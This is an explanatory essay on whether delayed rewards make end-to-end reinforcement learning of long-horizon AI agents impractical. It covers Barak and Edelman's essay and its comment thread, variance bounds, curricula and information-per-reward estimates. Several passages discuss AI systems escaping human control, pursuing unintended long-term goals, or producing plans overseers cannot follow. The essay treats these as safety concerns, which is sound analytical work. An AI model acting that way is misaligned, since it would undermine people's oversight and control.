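# Whether Long-Horizon Credit Assignment Makes End-to-End Training of Long-Horizon Agents Impractical

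## The argument that long tasks cannot be trained end to end

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring the results of its actions and making higher-scoring behaviour more likely. AI developers use it to turn language models, which begin as predictors of text, into agents that carry out tasks on a computer. The method is fairly straightforward for short tasks but harder for tasks that take hours or days, because the score may arrive only at the end.

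An agent might spend a day working on a program, starting from a description of what the program should do. It reads files, writes code, runs it, looks at the error messages and tries again, taking perhaps 2,000 actions. At the end of the day, the developer runs tests that the agent has not seen, and the outcome is a single pass or fail.

Researchers call one complete attempt of this kind an episode or rollout. The reward is an outcome reward, since it is based only on whether the finished program passes or fails. A process reward would score intermediate steps, such as writing a function that runs correctly. The horizon is the number of actions between a decision and its reward, although some researchers count it in tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Choosing a database at the tenth of 2,000 actions has a horizon of 1,990 actions, while the last correction of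 the day has a horizon of one or two.

In each round of training, the model attempts the task many times and the developer records its pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. A policy gradient method then adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make actions from successful attempts more likely and actions from failed ones less likely. But each attempt gets a single pass or fail for all 2,000 actions. A successful attempt may contain one good design decision, hundreds of routine commands and a few mistakes that the agent happened to fix, and the simplest policy gradient makes all of them more likely. Over many attempts, training should still make the mistakes less likely, because they occur more often in failures than in successes.

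Credit assignment is the problem of working out how much each action contributed to the reward. A value function can help by estimating, partway through an episode, how well the episode will end. If the estimate drops sharply after an action, that action was probably a mistake. But the value function is trained on the same final results, so it is also less accurate when there are few of them.

Training an agent end to end means adjusting the whole system according to whether it succeeded at the complete task. The alternative is to build a modular system, in which the developer trains or checks each part separately on its own shorter task. One part might write functions to pass given tests, and another might look for bugs. The argument examined here is that end-to-end training becomes too expensive as tasks grow longer, so developers will build capable long-running agents from skills learned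 on short tasks.

### Four meanings of "long"

Discussions of long tasks tend to mix up four quantities:

- the number of tokens: a model may write 50,000 tokens of reasoning about a mathematical problem and then submit one answer;
- the number of actions, such as commands, clicks or moves in a game;
- the time that a person would need for the same work, which is what METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures with its "time horizon": the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate;
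- the delay before the reward: an agent that sends one marketing email may wait a month for the sales figures.

How long a task takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for a machine. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* notes that AI systems of the time still failed many simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes, yet could quickly find information in texts that most people would need days to read.

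The difficulty of credit assignment depends mainly on how many decisions lie between an action and its reward. The email agent waits a month for its reward but has only one action to credit, although many other things may have affected sales in the meantime. A programming agent that gets a test result after every function may take 2,000 actions in a day and still have a horizon of 20. So agents that complete tasks that take people longer were not necessarily trained with later rewards.

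### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has six steps.

1. On a long task the reward comes only at the end. This is an empirical claim, and it varies by task. Some long tasks offer nothing to score before they finish, and others offer a good deal to a developer who looks for it.
2. Longer tasks need more episodes. Successes become rarer, so more episodes end without teaching much, and each success spreads its credit over more actions. How fast the number grows is a matter of mathematics once the assumptions are fixed, as the next section explains. Whether real agents meet the assumptions is an empirical matter.
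3. Each episode also costs more. This is close to arithmetic: twice as many actions of the same kind take at least twice the computation, and usually twice the time on the clock.
4. Beyond some length, direct training is unaffordable. This is empirical, and the limit moves. It depends on the price of computation, on the developer's budget and on what the finished agent is worth.
5. Short skills are cheap to learn, and an agent can combine them to do long tasks. These are two empirical claims. Language models are good evidence for cheap learning from short tasks, but whether the skills combine well is much more open to dispute.
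6. Therefore developers will assemble capable long-running agents from skills learned on short tasks. This is a forecast about what developers will do.

The forecast also needs a premise that the list leaves out, which is that a modest number of day-long episodes would not be enough. A developer can teach a model most of its skills through more efficient training and then train it on a modest number of complete tasks. If that is enough, the forecast may be wrong, or partly wrong, even if direct training is as inefficient as the argument claims.

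An inefficient method can also be practical if its results justify the computation. Developers' actual choices are a separate matter, because they might build modular systems for convenience or train end to end despite the expense.

### Barak and Edelman's essay

The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman state the argument most clearly in their November 2022 essay, *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. The essay is mainly about the fear that AI systems will escape human control and pursue long-term goals of their own. Barak and Edelman accept that very powerful AI will exist, but they doubt that systems with long-term goals would overpower people assisted by AI systems with only short-term goals. Part of their case concerns how systems with long-term goals learn.

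The argument starts from a system that chooses a sequence of actions and gets a reward only after H steps. If every step carries some chance of a dead end, the chance of a useful signal falls exponentially with H. In a hypothetical case where each action has a 1 per cent chance of a dead end, about 37 per cent of episodes get through 100 actions without one, and about one in 23,000 gets through 1,000.

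Barak and Edelman call this a fundamental obstacle to reinforcement learning in open-ended settings. They also explain why it did not stop AlphaZero, the program that mastered chess and Go through reinforcement learning. Unlike the real world, chess allows few moves at any moment, and a program can return to an earlier position and try something else.

Software falls in between. The programming agent can type almost anything, so it has far more choices than a chess player, but a developer can copy the computer it works on and restart it from any point. Many of its mistakes are also reversible. If the agent breaks a function, for example, it can restore the old version. The exponential fall in the signal applies to dead ends that cannot be reversed, which are much more common in some kinds of work than in others. Barak and Edelman write only that the signal "may" shrink in this way.

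From this they conclude that there will be powerful AI systems whose training rewards depend on a short span of outputs. Their standard example is next-token prediction, in which a language model predicts the next token of a text and the prediction is scored immediately. People may later use the model for long tasks, even though it was scored on one token at a time during training.

Barak and Edelman argue that most of a system's abilities will already be in place when training ends. This is their reply to the possible objection that an agent would learn long-range skills on the job. A worker who reads ten pages a day takes in about 2 million tokens a year, and they expect future systems to train on about a trillion. They equate that with 5 million years of reading, but their own figures give 500,000 years, which still supports their argument.

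The conclusion is only that powerful systems trained on short-term objectives will exist. This does not rule out other systems trained on long-term objectives, or a system trained on both in succession.

Barak and Edelman count winning a game of chess, designing a bridge and writing software to a specification as short-term goals. Their long-term goals are on the scale of a company's strategy for the next decade, so the day-long programming task is short by their standard. The mathematical point about H steps has no such threshold and should apply to 2,000 actions as much as to ten years. Evidence from agents that work for hours or days is therefore much more relevant to the claim about training than to the essay's thesis about world takeover.

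The essay also questions how much long-range ability is worth. Barak and Edelman compare strategy to weather forecasting, where elaborate models beat simple ones over a few days but lose their advantage further out. If the world is that chaotic, a developer would gain little from training over very long horizons, even if it were cheap. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, disagreed in an exchange in *All of boazbarak's Comments + Replies*. She argued that processes in the world run on many timescales at once, and that a planner can start from the slow ones and work back to the fast ones. Edelman conceded in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies* that the supporting evidence about the intelligence of chief executives might be the weakest point in the article.

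The question matters for safety because end-to-end training favours any actions that lead to a passing result, including ones that nobody intended or can follow. People can inspect more of a system whose parts are trained on short, checkable tasks. That advantage is not guaranteed, since Kosoy pointed out to Barak that selecting for success on a short-term goal might still produce an agent with long-term goals.

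### The estimate of 100 billion steps

In the discussion under the essay, a commenter, apparently Barak himself, made a sharper version of the argument, asking whether the current way of building AI was "almost in direct contradiction to long-term goals". The reasoning starts from a rule of thumb that training takes roughly one step per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 100 billion steps, and something has to evaluate the model's output at each one. Each evaluation should therefore be quick, which favors short, bounded tasks.

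For the programming agent, whose episodes each last a day, one hundred billion episodes would add up to more than 270 million years of work. Running many copies in parallel would shorten the wait, but the developer would still have to pay for all of that work.

Barak had raised a related obstacle to more general AI some months earlier, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (June 2022). The computation needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its size. This follows from the same rule of thumb, because a model twice as large needs about twice as many steps, and each step takes about twice the computation.

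The estimate is weak because its rule describes a language model that starts with random parameters and learns everything it knows from text, with a score at every token. A model already trained this way can write working code before reinforcement learning begins, and it may need far less training on complete tasks than one step per parameter. The estimate is a strong reason not to train an agent from scratch on day-long episodes, but it gives little idea of how many such episodes an already capable model would need.

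### The forecast

Another commenter asked whether this was a prediction that AI systems in, say, 2026 would be unable to work mostly on their own for long periods, and offered to bet on it. The reply, again apparently from Barak, was instead a prediction that any long-running AI would be "composed of pieces", each of which soon makes some progress that people can understand.

He gave the example of a self-driving car, which he expected would eventually be able to drive from New York to Los Angeles by splitting the journey into many small trips. He expected that nobody would train it by sending it on the whole journey over and over, on real or simulated roads, and rewarding it only if it reached Los Angeles.

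The forecast allows for long-running agents, so their arrival does not refute it. How accurate it was depends on how developers trained them, which later sections cover. The forecast also conflates several features that need not occur together. A developer can train separate components and connect them, or train one large model on short tasks and let it break up long ones as it works. A model can also work in small, readable steps even though its training included rewards for the whole task. All three would look like the car that drives from point to point, but only the last involves any end-to-end training.

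Driving is also a favourable example, because the car gets constant feedback from lane markings, other vehicles and the map, and how it crossed Ohio hardly matters once it reaches Nevada. In programming, by contrast, the database that the agent chose in the morning constrains everything it writes in the afternoon, and each function can pass its own tests while the whole design is wrong. A commenter in a related discussion proposed a useful check, which is that a task divides easily if an employer could dismiss the worker at any moment and hand the job to a capable stranger.

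### Replies in the discussion

One commenter accepted part of the 100-billion-step estimate. The commenter called late feedback a "headwind" that would make AI systems worse at complex skills that can only be judged over long periods, but did not consider it a strong argument against systems that pursue distant goals. The commenter argued that language models already understood a good deal about how events unfold over months and years, although they had learned by predicting the next token. A capable model could therefore adapt quickly to long tasks with a little further training.

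The same commenter reported that people who worked on AI safety had long discussed the problem under the name "horizon length", and that a fairly common view had training cost rising roughly in proportion to the horizon. On that view, going from 100 actions to 1,000 multiplies the cost by ten. If each action instead carries a 1 per cent chance of a dead end, the same change makes surviving episodes about 8,500 times rarer, and each episode also costs more. A developer can budget for a tenfold increase but not for one of that size, so much of the dispute is about whether the cost of real training grows proportionally or exponentially with the horizon.

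Some people doubted that there was much of a penalty, arguing that almost every long task gives plenty of early feedback to someone who knows what to look for. The programming agent's code either runs or crashes within seconds, and an experienced engineer can often see by noon that a project is in trouble. This objection challenges the first step of the argument. It is strongest in fields such as software, where checks are easy to run, and weaker where early signs are misleading. For example, a quick fix may pass today's tests but make next week's work harder.

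Others held that most long-range planning is short-range reasoning about distant questions. Someone who plans a ten-year project spends an afternoon listing options, looking for flaws and revising the plan, and a model can practise these skills on problems with quick answers. The commenter who reported this view largely shared it, but thought that forming new concepts or coming to understand a field deeply may involve longer horizons in a way that nobody has measured.

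Sam Marks made a related point to Edelman, that writing a plan for long-term profit is itself a short task. A developer could train a model on plans that people wrote, with labels for their quality, and the model might reach the level of a human expert. This would avoid the problem of late reward, because training would not have to wait for any plan to play out. Edelman objected that the success of such a plan still depends on long-term results. He then accepted that a system rewarded for predicted consequences might be a middle ground between his short-term and long-term AI, although it still seemed to him closer to the long-term kind. The method is limited by the labels, which can be no better than people's ability to recognise a good plan in advance.

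One commenter argued that modular AI would eventually beat monolithic AI in real applications, because data about complex systems over long periods will always be scarce and dividing the problem shrinks the space that training has to search. The commenter thought this benefit justified some clumsiness where the parts meet. The reply was that real work does not divide neatly into separate skills. A person who builds a web service needs to understand code, servers and users together, and large language models had been moving towards combining the same kinds of knowledge.

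One of the essay's authors, apparently Barak, described the modular approach more concretely. In a software company, different AI systems would propose a feature, write it, test it, deploy it and measure its effect. Each would have its own objective, so the bug-finder would be rewarded for finding bugs and the programmer for writing code without them. His critic agreed that companies would probably divide the work, but thought it unrealistic to train the systems separately and hope they would work well as a team. Each would need to learn its job in a world where other AI systems did the other jobs, which would again require some training on the joint result. Dividing the work could also take a long time. One guess from the wider debate is that it might take two months to split a six-month software project cleanly enough for workers with no view of the whole to carry it out.

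The participant who had offered the bet asked whether the forecast ruled out end-to-end training entirely or allowed a small amount. Two OpenAI systems seemed to the participant to be precedents for a small amount: WebGPT, which answered questions by browsing the web, and an agent that played Minecraft. As the participant remembered, both had learned mostly by other means before a short period of end-to-end reinforcement learning. The participant expected that systems running more than about 100,000 sequential steps of computation would probably still get some end-to-end training.

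This narrowed the disagreement a good deal. A further comment suggested that a system that already works in small, human-like steps would mostly keep working that way, with better judgement, after a little end-to-end training on whether it reached the goal. It would drop strategies that fail for it in practice and choose better among the rest. Long end-to-end training might produce plans that people could not follow, but it could take a great deal of computation. The commenter thought something close to the essay's picture was the most likely outcome, but still saw enough ways for it to go wrong to be worried.

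Barak's later wording is more cautious than the talk of contradiction. Commenting as boazbarak, he wrote that longer horizons need more "tricks" to make end-to-end learning work, to the point where it "might not really be end to end". This is partly right, since a developer who adds rewards for subgoals has shortened the horizon. But this wording also makes the forecast harder to test, because almost any successful training run will include some technique that a defender could count as a trick.

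Barak also considered cost. If performance improves less and less as the horizon grows while training costs rise quickly, the most economical horizon could stay fairly short for a long time. He gave two reasons to expect rising costs: a weakening training signal and a shortage of data about long tasks. This argument holds even if long training is possible, as long as the money is better spent on more training on short tasks. He posed it as a question about how performance scales with the horizon, and had no measurements to answer it.

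## What mathematics says about learning from a reward at the end

Mathematics partly answers Barak's question about how training scales with the horizon. The second step of the argument combines two difficulties that grow at very different rates. One is noise, because a successful episode does not show which of its actions deserve the credit. Noise increases the compute needed to train on long tasks, but at a rate that a developer can plan for. The other is that the agent may never succeed, which leaves it with nothing to learn from. This can stop training altogether, although a better starting model may remove the problem.

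### Why every action gets the same credit

Suppose an agent takes H actions in an episode and then gets a reward r, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. For each action, there is a direction in which to change the model's parameters so that the action becomes slightly more likely in the same situation. Call these directions s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_H. (Technically, each is the gradient of the logarithm of the action's probability.) The basic policy gradient method uses one episode to estimate how the parameters should change:

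estimated change = r × (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_H)

Multiplying out the brackets gives r × s₁, r × s₂ and so on, so every action has the same weight, r. In the day-long programming episode, the choice of database and a mistyped command both get a weight of 1 if the episode passes and 0 if it fails.

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common method for language models, improves the weights by comparing several attempts at the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If 4 of 16 attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so every action in a passing attempt gets a weight of 0.75 and every action in a failing one gets −0.25. Some versions also divide by the spread of the rewards. GRPO still gives all the actions in an attempt the same weight, so it assigns no credit within the attempt, as Wei, Pu and colleagues point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026).

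The method still works on average. Making one action more likely makes its alternatives less likely, so the changes cancel out over many episodes when the choice has no effect on the result. They don't fully cancel for an action that raises the chance of success, and the remainder is the signal for that action. Its size depends on how much the action changes the chance of success, and adding irrelevant actions to the episode does not increase it.

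The noise can grow with every action, though. Wei and colleagues give a standard bound, which follows in three steps:

1. Each action gives the parameters a random push, whose average squared size is at most some number C.
2. Pushes from different actions are uncorrelated, because each one averages to zero whatever happened before it. The average squared size of their sum is therefore at most C × H.
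3. The reward is never more than 1, so multiplying by it cannot make the sum larger. The variance of the estimate from one episode is at most C × H, and averaging over B episodes reduces this limit to C × H / B.

The updates from different actions interfere with one another because they all change the same parameters. If the database choice had its own parameters, the other 1,999 actions would not affect them.

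### The cost of a task ten times longer

Suppose C is 1, the noise is as large as the bound allows, and the signal for one important decision is 0.1. With 100 actions, the noise in a single episode is typically 10, the square root of 100. Averaging over 10,000 episodes reduces it to 0.1, the same size as the signal. With 1,000 actions, the noise in a single episode is typically about 32, and reducing it to 0.1 takes 100,000 episodes.

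The number of episodes therefore rises in proportion to the length of the task, and so does the computation each episode takes. The short task takes 10,000 episodes of 100 actions, or 1 million actions. The long one takes 100,000 episodes of 1,000 actions, or 100 million. So a task ten times longer takes a hundred times as much computation. This is faster than the proportional growth one of Barak and Edelman's commenters described, but much slower than exponential growth.

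The estimate could be too low, because a language model also has to process a growing record of its earlier actions. It could also be too high, because many actions may matter on a long task, and their signals can add up in the shared parameters. The bound on noise relative to signal assumes only that the total signal does not shrink below some fixed size, but Wei and colleagues found that this signal grew with the horizon in simulated control tasks.

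Developers who already use large batches may also notice little difference. Wei and colleagues measure how closely the estimated change matches the right direction, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. For an estimate that is right on average, the agreement is roughly 1/√(1 + ν/B), where B is the number of episodes in the batch and ν is the noise scale, the variance from one episode divided by the squared size of the signal. With 10,000 episodes, a rise in ν from 100 to 1,000 lowers the agreement only from 0.995 to 0.95, but a rise from 10,000 to 100,000 lowers it from 0.71 to 0.30. A value function can reduce the noise, but its errors may point the estimate in the wrong direction, which a larger batch cannot correct.

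The power of H also depends on the assumptions. If rewards add up over the episode instead of staying between 0 and 1, standard bounds on the variance grow with the cube of H, according to Wei and colleagues. *Ranking Policy Gradient* (2019) derives a bound that grows with the square of H.

*Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) gives a bound that stays finite however long the task is. The bound relies on discounting, which gives later rewards less weight. If each step of delay takes 1 per cent off a reward, a reward after 2,000 actions keeps about two billionths of its value. When the only reward comes at the end, discounting shrinks the signal as much as the noise, so it gives no real advantage.

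A proof sketch in *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) covers the simplest case, where the steps of a task are independent and later rewards therefore do not depend on the current action. A value function soon learns the average of those later rewards, after which a longer horizon only changes the variance of the noise. In real tasks, though, an early decision often affects what the agent can do later. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, cautions that no universal multiplier links variance to horizon, because the variance also depends on what the method subtracts from the reward, how the gradient contributions of different actions are correlated, and which episodes the model tends to produce.

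### Finding the first success

The quadratic estimate assumes that the signal does not shrink as the task gets longer. This fails when successes become rare.

Suppose a task has H steps, the agent gets each one right with probability q, independently of the others, and a single wrong step ruins the attempt. The chance of success is then q^H. In the earlier example, where each action had a 1 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, q is 99 per cent.

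| Chance of doing each step correctly | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The figure of 37 per cent recurs because the pass rate depends almost entirely on the expected number of errors. One expected error gives a pass rate of about 37 per cent, and ten give about 0.004 to 0.005 per cent. So a model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can do tasks ten times as long at the same pass rate.

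If every attempt in a group fails, every reward equals the average and GRPO gives every action a weight of zero, so the developer has paid for attempts that do not change the model. If an agent has a 99 per cent chance of completing each step correctly, at least one of 16 attempts passes in 99.9 per cent of groups on the 100-step task. On the 1,000-step task, only about one group in 1,450 includes a pass. The developer would need about 23,000 attempts, or 23 million steps, for each success. Even a success provides little information, because the reward is a single pass or fail.

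*h1* (2025) analyses a similar model, in which the chance of success is a product of step probabilities. It finds that, when training directly at horizon H, the batch size needed to get most of the possible improvement from an update grows exponentially with H. The possible improvement from each update also shrinks exponentially as H grows.

In the worked example, the number of episodes needed depends only on the pass rate, p. Every successful attempt consists of the same correct steps, so the basic estimate is either one fixed change or zero, and its noise scale is (1 − p)/p. With 99 per cent accuracy per step, this is 1.7 for 100 steps and about 23,000 for 1,000 steps. If the model improves to 99.9 per cent per step, the noise scale for 1,000 steps falls to 1.7. The linear growth in noise comes from choices that don't affect the result, which are absent from this example. A programming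 agent makes many of them, such as what to call a variable.

The assumption of independent errors also matters. Suppose that a model does 99.99 per cent of steps correctly on half of its tasks and 98.01 per cent on the other half. Its average is still 99 per cent, but its pass rate on 1,000-step tasks is about 45 per cent instead of 0.004 per cent, because it completes most of the easier tasks. Training can then start on those tasks, although the harder ones still produce almost no successes.

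### Better starting models and shorter tasks

The starting model therefore largely determines how long a task can be before direct training stalls. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) studies this through the coverage coefficient, which is roughly the number of responses a developer must draw from the base model to get a good one by chance. In the worked example, the coefficient is about 2.7 for 100 steps and 23,000 for 1,000 steps.

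They prove, for a simplified kind of language model, that any algorithm within their framework must generate at least about that many responses, unless training keeps the model so close to the base model that a lower limit applies. The algorithm can score far fewer of them if it chooses carefully which ones. This helps when scoring takes more work than generating, as when a person has to check a proof. It helps much less with an agent that works for a day, because each episode takes a day to generate.

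Foster and colleagues show that, under further assumptions, exploring one step at a time can avoid the need for coverage of whole responses. The base model then needs a reasonable chance of making the next good choice, rather than of making all of them in a row. The analysis assumes the learner can return to intermediate points, which is often practical in software but would be much harder in a marketing campaign.

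Another approach is a curriculum, which starts with easier or shorter tasks and works up. Suppose the 1,000-step task, at 99 per cent per step, is divided into ten stages of 100 steps. Each stage takes about 2.7 attempts per success. Direct training needs all ten stages to succeed in the same attempt, so the ten figures are multiplied, giving about 23,000 attempts per success. If the developer can train each stage separately, the figures are added instead, giving about 27 attempts for one success at every stage.

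*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) gives a general condition for an exponential saving of this kind. If direct training needs N samples and a curriculum has K stages, each stage should need only about the K-th root of N samples. The worked example meets this condition, since the tenth root of 23,000 is about 2.7.

*h1* analyzes a curriculum that gradually lengthens the tasks, where each depth requires a skill that the model can learn only from tasks at least that long. This curriculum reduces the number of samples needed from exponential to polynomial in H, as long as the signal for each skill does not fade too quickly while the skill improves. It is equivalent to giving a reward at every step. In *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent* (2025), a teacher instead adjusts the pass condition so that half of the attempts pass at first,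 then tightens it as the model learns. For a tree of choices with depth H, this takes on the order of H³ attempts, while direct training takes a number exponential in H.

*Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (2026) shows that a model can learn to solve long problems if it starts with a constant chance of solving short ones of the same kind. The work needed to get started depends on the model's coverage of the short problems, which can be far better than its coverage of the long ones.

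These results support the argument for learning from short tasks, but they don't show that training should end with them. In *h1*, the model still trains at the full horizon with an outcome reward, which is useful by then because the model's pass rate is high enough. All of these proofs assume that the tasks have suitable easier versions. A developer can easily make a longer sum out of shorter ones, but a short programming exercise may never require the agent to deal with the consequences of a design decision it made 1,000 actions earlier.

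### Bounds on the number of episodes

In a separate body of work, theorists study how many episodes an algorithm needs if it explores as well as possible. Most of this work concerns small "tabular" problems, where all S states (situations) and all A actions can be listed. The algorithm must find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, whose average reward is within ε of the best possible. To compare short and long tasks fairly, theorists limit the total reward in an episode to 1, whatever its length.

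The older guarantees grew polynomially with the horizon H. *Is Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Bandits?* (Zhang, Ji and Du, 2020) lists several. The bound for the 2017 UBEV algorithm has a leading term of SAH²/ε² episodes, and the bound for the 2020 UCBADV algorithm has a lower-order term that includes H⁶. Most of these guarantees also assumed that no single step gives more than 1/H of the total reward, which excludes tasks whose whole reward comes at the end.

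In 2018, Nan Jiang and Alekh Agarwal conjectured that the number of episodes needed to learn must grow at least polynomially with the horizon H, the number of steps in an episode. Wang, Du and colleagues disproved this in *Is Long Horizon Reinforcement Learning More Difficult Than Short Horizon Reinforcement Learning?* (2020). Their algorithm needs a number of episodes that grows only with powers of the logarithm of H, even if the whole reward comes at the end. The logarithm doubles when H increases from 100 to 10,000.

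This is possible because a long episode in a small problem visits the same states again and again. Each visit shows what an action does there. The algorithm stores these observations and uses them to simulate episodes for policies it has never tried. More policies are worth considering as H grows, but the number of episodes needed to compare them grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies.

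An earlier bound on the number of episodes needed to learn a near-optimal policy grows roughly as S⁵A⁴/ε³, where S is the number of states, A is the number of actions and ε is the allowed error. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially. Zhang and colleagues reduced the bound to SA/ε² + S²A/ε, ignoring constants and logarithms, with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time. For 100 states, 10 actions and an ε of 0.1, their formula gives about 1.1 million episodes, and the horizon hardly affects this number. When ε is small enough, the number of episodes is close to the minimum for a problem with only one step.

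Both results assume that the rules of the problem stay the same throughout the episode. If an action can have a different effect at each step, the number of episodes needed is again proportional to H.

So a long horizon is not always an obstacle. The number of different states may matter more, and for language models that number is enormous. A language model's state usually consists of everything it has read and written so far, so no state occurs twice in an episode. With only two choices at each step, there are more than a million possible histories after 20 steps. After 2,000 steps, the number of histories has about 600 digits, so a guarantee that grows with S is of no practical use.

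A neural network can treat similar situations alike. A missing file at action 1,500 looks much like a missing file at action 50, so learning to handle one helps with the other. The tabular theorems do not account for this, so they cannot show that training a language model on long tasks takes few episodes. But they refute the general claim that the number of episodes has to grow quickly with the horizon.

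### Outcome rewards and process rewards

*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) considers an agent that learns from a fixed collection of past episodes, each with one total reward. It proves that, under certain conditions, what the agent loses by getting only the total rather than a reward for each step is at most polynomial in the horizon.

The method first finds the step-by-step rewards that best explain the total rewards. Similarly, a shopper could work out the price of each item from many receipts that list different combinations of items but show only the total price. An algorithm designed for process rewards can then use the estimated rewards as if someone had supplied them.

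The error in judging a policy is at most proportional to H^(3/2) divided by the square root of the number of episodes, where H is the number of steps in the task. Keeping this limit constant on a task ten times longer takes 1,000 times as many episodes. Theorists' claim that outcome and process rewards are equivalent "up to polynomial factors" allows for an increase this large, which a developer might be unable to afford. Because the formula gives only an upper limit, the number of episodes actually needed may be much lower.

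The result also depends on how well the past episodes cover the states and actions that a better policy would reach. Suppose a problem consists of 20 two-way choices, none of which affects the next state. If the agent chose at random in the past episodes, half of them contain the right option at any given step, but only about one in a million contains all 20 right options. Jia and colleagues prove that covering the individual steps is enough, which can be an exponential improvement over having to cover complete episodes.

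Language models lose this advantage if every token counts as an action. Jia and colleagues note in their analysis of a related training method that the final state then contains the entire episode, so covering that state is as hard as covering the episode. The favourable result therefore applies better to a robot that can reach the same position by many routes. A programming agent would benefit if different histories led to the same program state and the agent could ignore their differences.

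*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to agents that gather their own experience. Its bound grows with H³/ε², multiplied by measures of coverage and of how complex the possible rewards are. The paper also constructs a family of problems that are easy to learn from process rewards, but for which the number of episodes needed with outcome rewards grows exponentially with the number of features on which the reward depends. These problems have only two steps, so the horizon cannot be the cause of the exponential growth, which comes from how the reward combines the features.

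None of these theorems proves that, in general, the amount of training needed to learn from outcome rewards grows exponentially with task length. They also do not show that training a language model this way is practical, because their guarantees require kinds of coverage that the model may lack.

### Room to recover from mistakes

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, gave several reasons to doubt that longer tasks must be harder. A chess grandmaster may lose a very fast game but win a slow one against the same opponent. A Go master can build up small advantages when moves are unlimited, but would have to take reckless risks if limited to 70 moves. An AI chief executive that judges job candidates poorly could still build a good team by dismissing bad hires and trying again. A language model that reasons at length before answering can find and correct its own errors.

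He was also sceptical of bounds on regret, which is the total amount by which an agent falls short of the ideal strategy. Regret can only grow as an episode goes on, so it makes longer tasks look worse even when the extra time lets the agent achieve more.

Another of his examples is an agent that plays 1,000 games of noughts and crosses and only then learns its total score. He did not expect this to be much harder than learning from a single game. The noise formulas partly support this expectation. The signals from the 1,000 games add up in the same parameters, so the agent needs about as many episodes as it would if each episode were one game. But each episode contains 1,000 games, so training still takes about 1,000 times as many games.

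The pass rate in the q^H example is much higher if the agent can recover from errors. Suppose it still makes an error on 1 per cent of steps, but notices and repairs nine out of ten. Only 0.1 per cent of steps now ruin the attempt, the same as if the agent made a tenth as many errors and repaired none. The pass rate on 1,000 steps rises from 0.004 per cent to 37 per cent. If the agent repairs 99 out of 100 errors, the pass rate is 90 per cent.

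If the agent can repair every error, extra time matters even more. Suppose that each wrong action undoes one step of progress and has no other effect. An agent with exactly 1,000 actions for a 1,000-step task fails if it makes a single error, so it still succeeds only 0.004 per cent of the time. With 10 per cent more time, or 1,100 actions, it can make up to 50 errors and finish the task. It makes about 11 on average, so it almost always succeeds.

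This is a strong objection to treating the length of an episode as the number of steps that must all go right. But it concerns the same task given more or less time, and a developer who moves from small programs to large ones also increases the amount of work that has to be correct. As long as some errors can't be repaired, the success rate still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, only more slowly. The agent that repairs nine errors out of ten passes 37 per cent of 1,000-step tasks, but only about 0.005 per cent of 10,000-step tasks.

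Gwern went further and doubted that there was a meaningful correlation between how long-term a task is and how badly AI systems do at it. The worked example supports this only where the agent can notice and correct nearly all of its errors. It may not notice a poor choice of database, for example, until the final tests, when there is no time left to change it.

Recovery also does little to reduce noise. The basic policy gradient still gives a mistake the same credit as the actions that repair it, and the extra actions lengthen the episode and add some noise. In the example with 1,100 actions, though, the episode is only 10 per cent longer, which by the quadratic estimate increases the training required by about 21 per cent. That increase is small compared with the benefit, since the agent would almost never succeed without recovery.

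## How much information one reward carries

A simpler version of the argument concerns the amount of information in the training signal rather than its noise. In pre-training, when a language model learns to predict text, every token in the training data provides a correction to the model's prediction of that token. With an outcome reward, a developer may pay for an episode of a million tokens and get one yes-or-no answer.

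Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Identifying one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits, so identifying one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes about 17 bits.

The programming agent reads files and error messages all day, but only the reward gives a training update new information about what the developer wants. *LoRA Without Regret* (John Schulman and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) explains why. A policy gradient update is the sum of the directions s₁ + s₂ + … + s_H, multiplied by a weight that depends on the reward. The directions depend on what the model did before anyone scored it, so only the weight, a single number, can add that information. If the weight can take B different values, it carries at most log₂ B bits. That is one bit for a pass or fail and four bits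 for a scale with 16 grades, regardless of episode length or model size.

This proof covers only policy gradients. An agent also trained to predict what it will see next, such as the error message a command will produce, could learn a good deal even from a failed episode.

### Ord's estimate

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) counts bits to compare pre-training with reinforcement learning. For pre-training, Ord starts with 16 bits per token, roughly what it takes to identify one token in the vocabularies of GPT-3 and GPT-4. The figure soon falls to about 11 as the model learns which tokens are common. The model then learns to predict much of a text from its context, so Ord assumes about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training.

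Ord uses two episode lengths for reinforcement learning. The first is for reasoning models. The original version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and a later version used 23,000. Ord assumes roughly 10,000 tokens per episode, so one bit per episode comes to 0.0001 bits per token. The second is for agents, and he bases it on METR's tests of OpenAI's o3. METR let the model use about 16 million tokens per task, including what it read, and o3 passed half of the tasks that take people about an hour and a half. Ord guesses that such a task needs about 1 million written tokens, which gives at most one bit per million tokens. He has to guess because the major developers rarely publish their episode lengths.

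His main claim is that reinforcement learning provides 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information for the same computation. At 3 bits per token, his two examples give larger ratios of 30,000 and 3 million.

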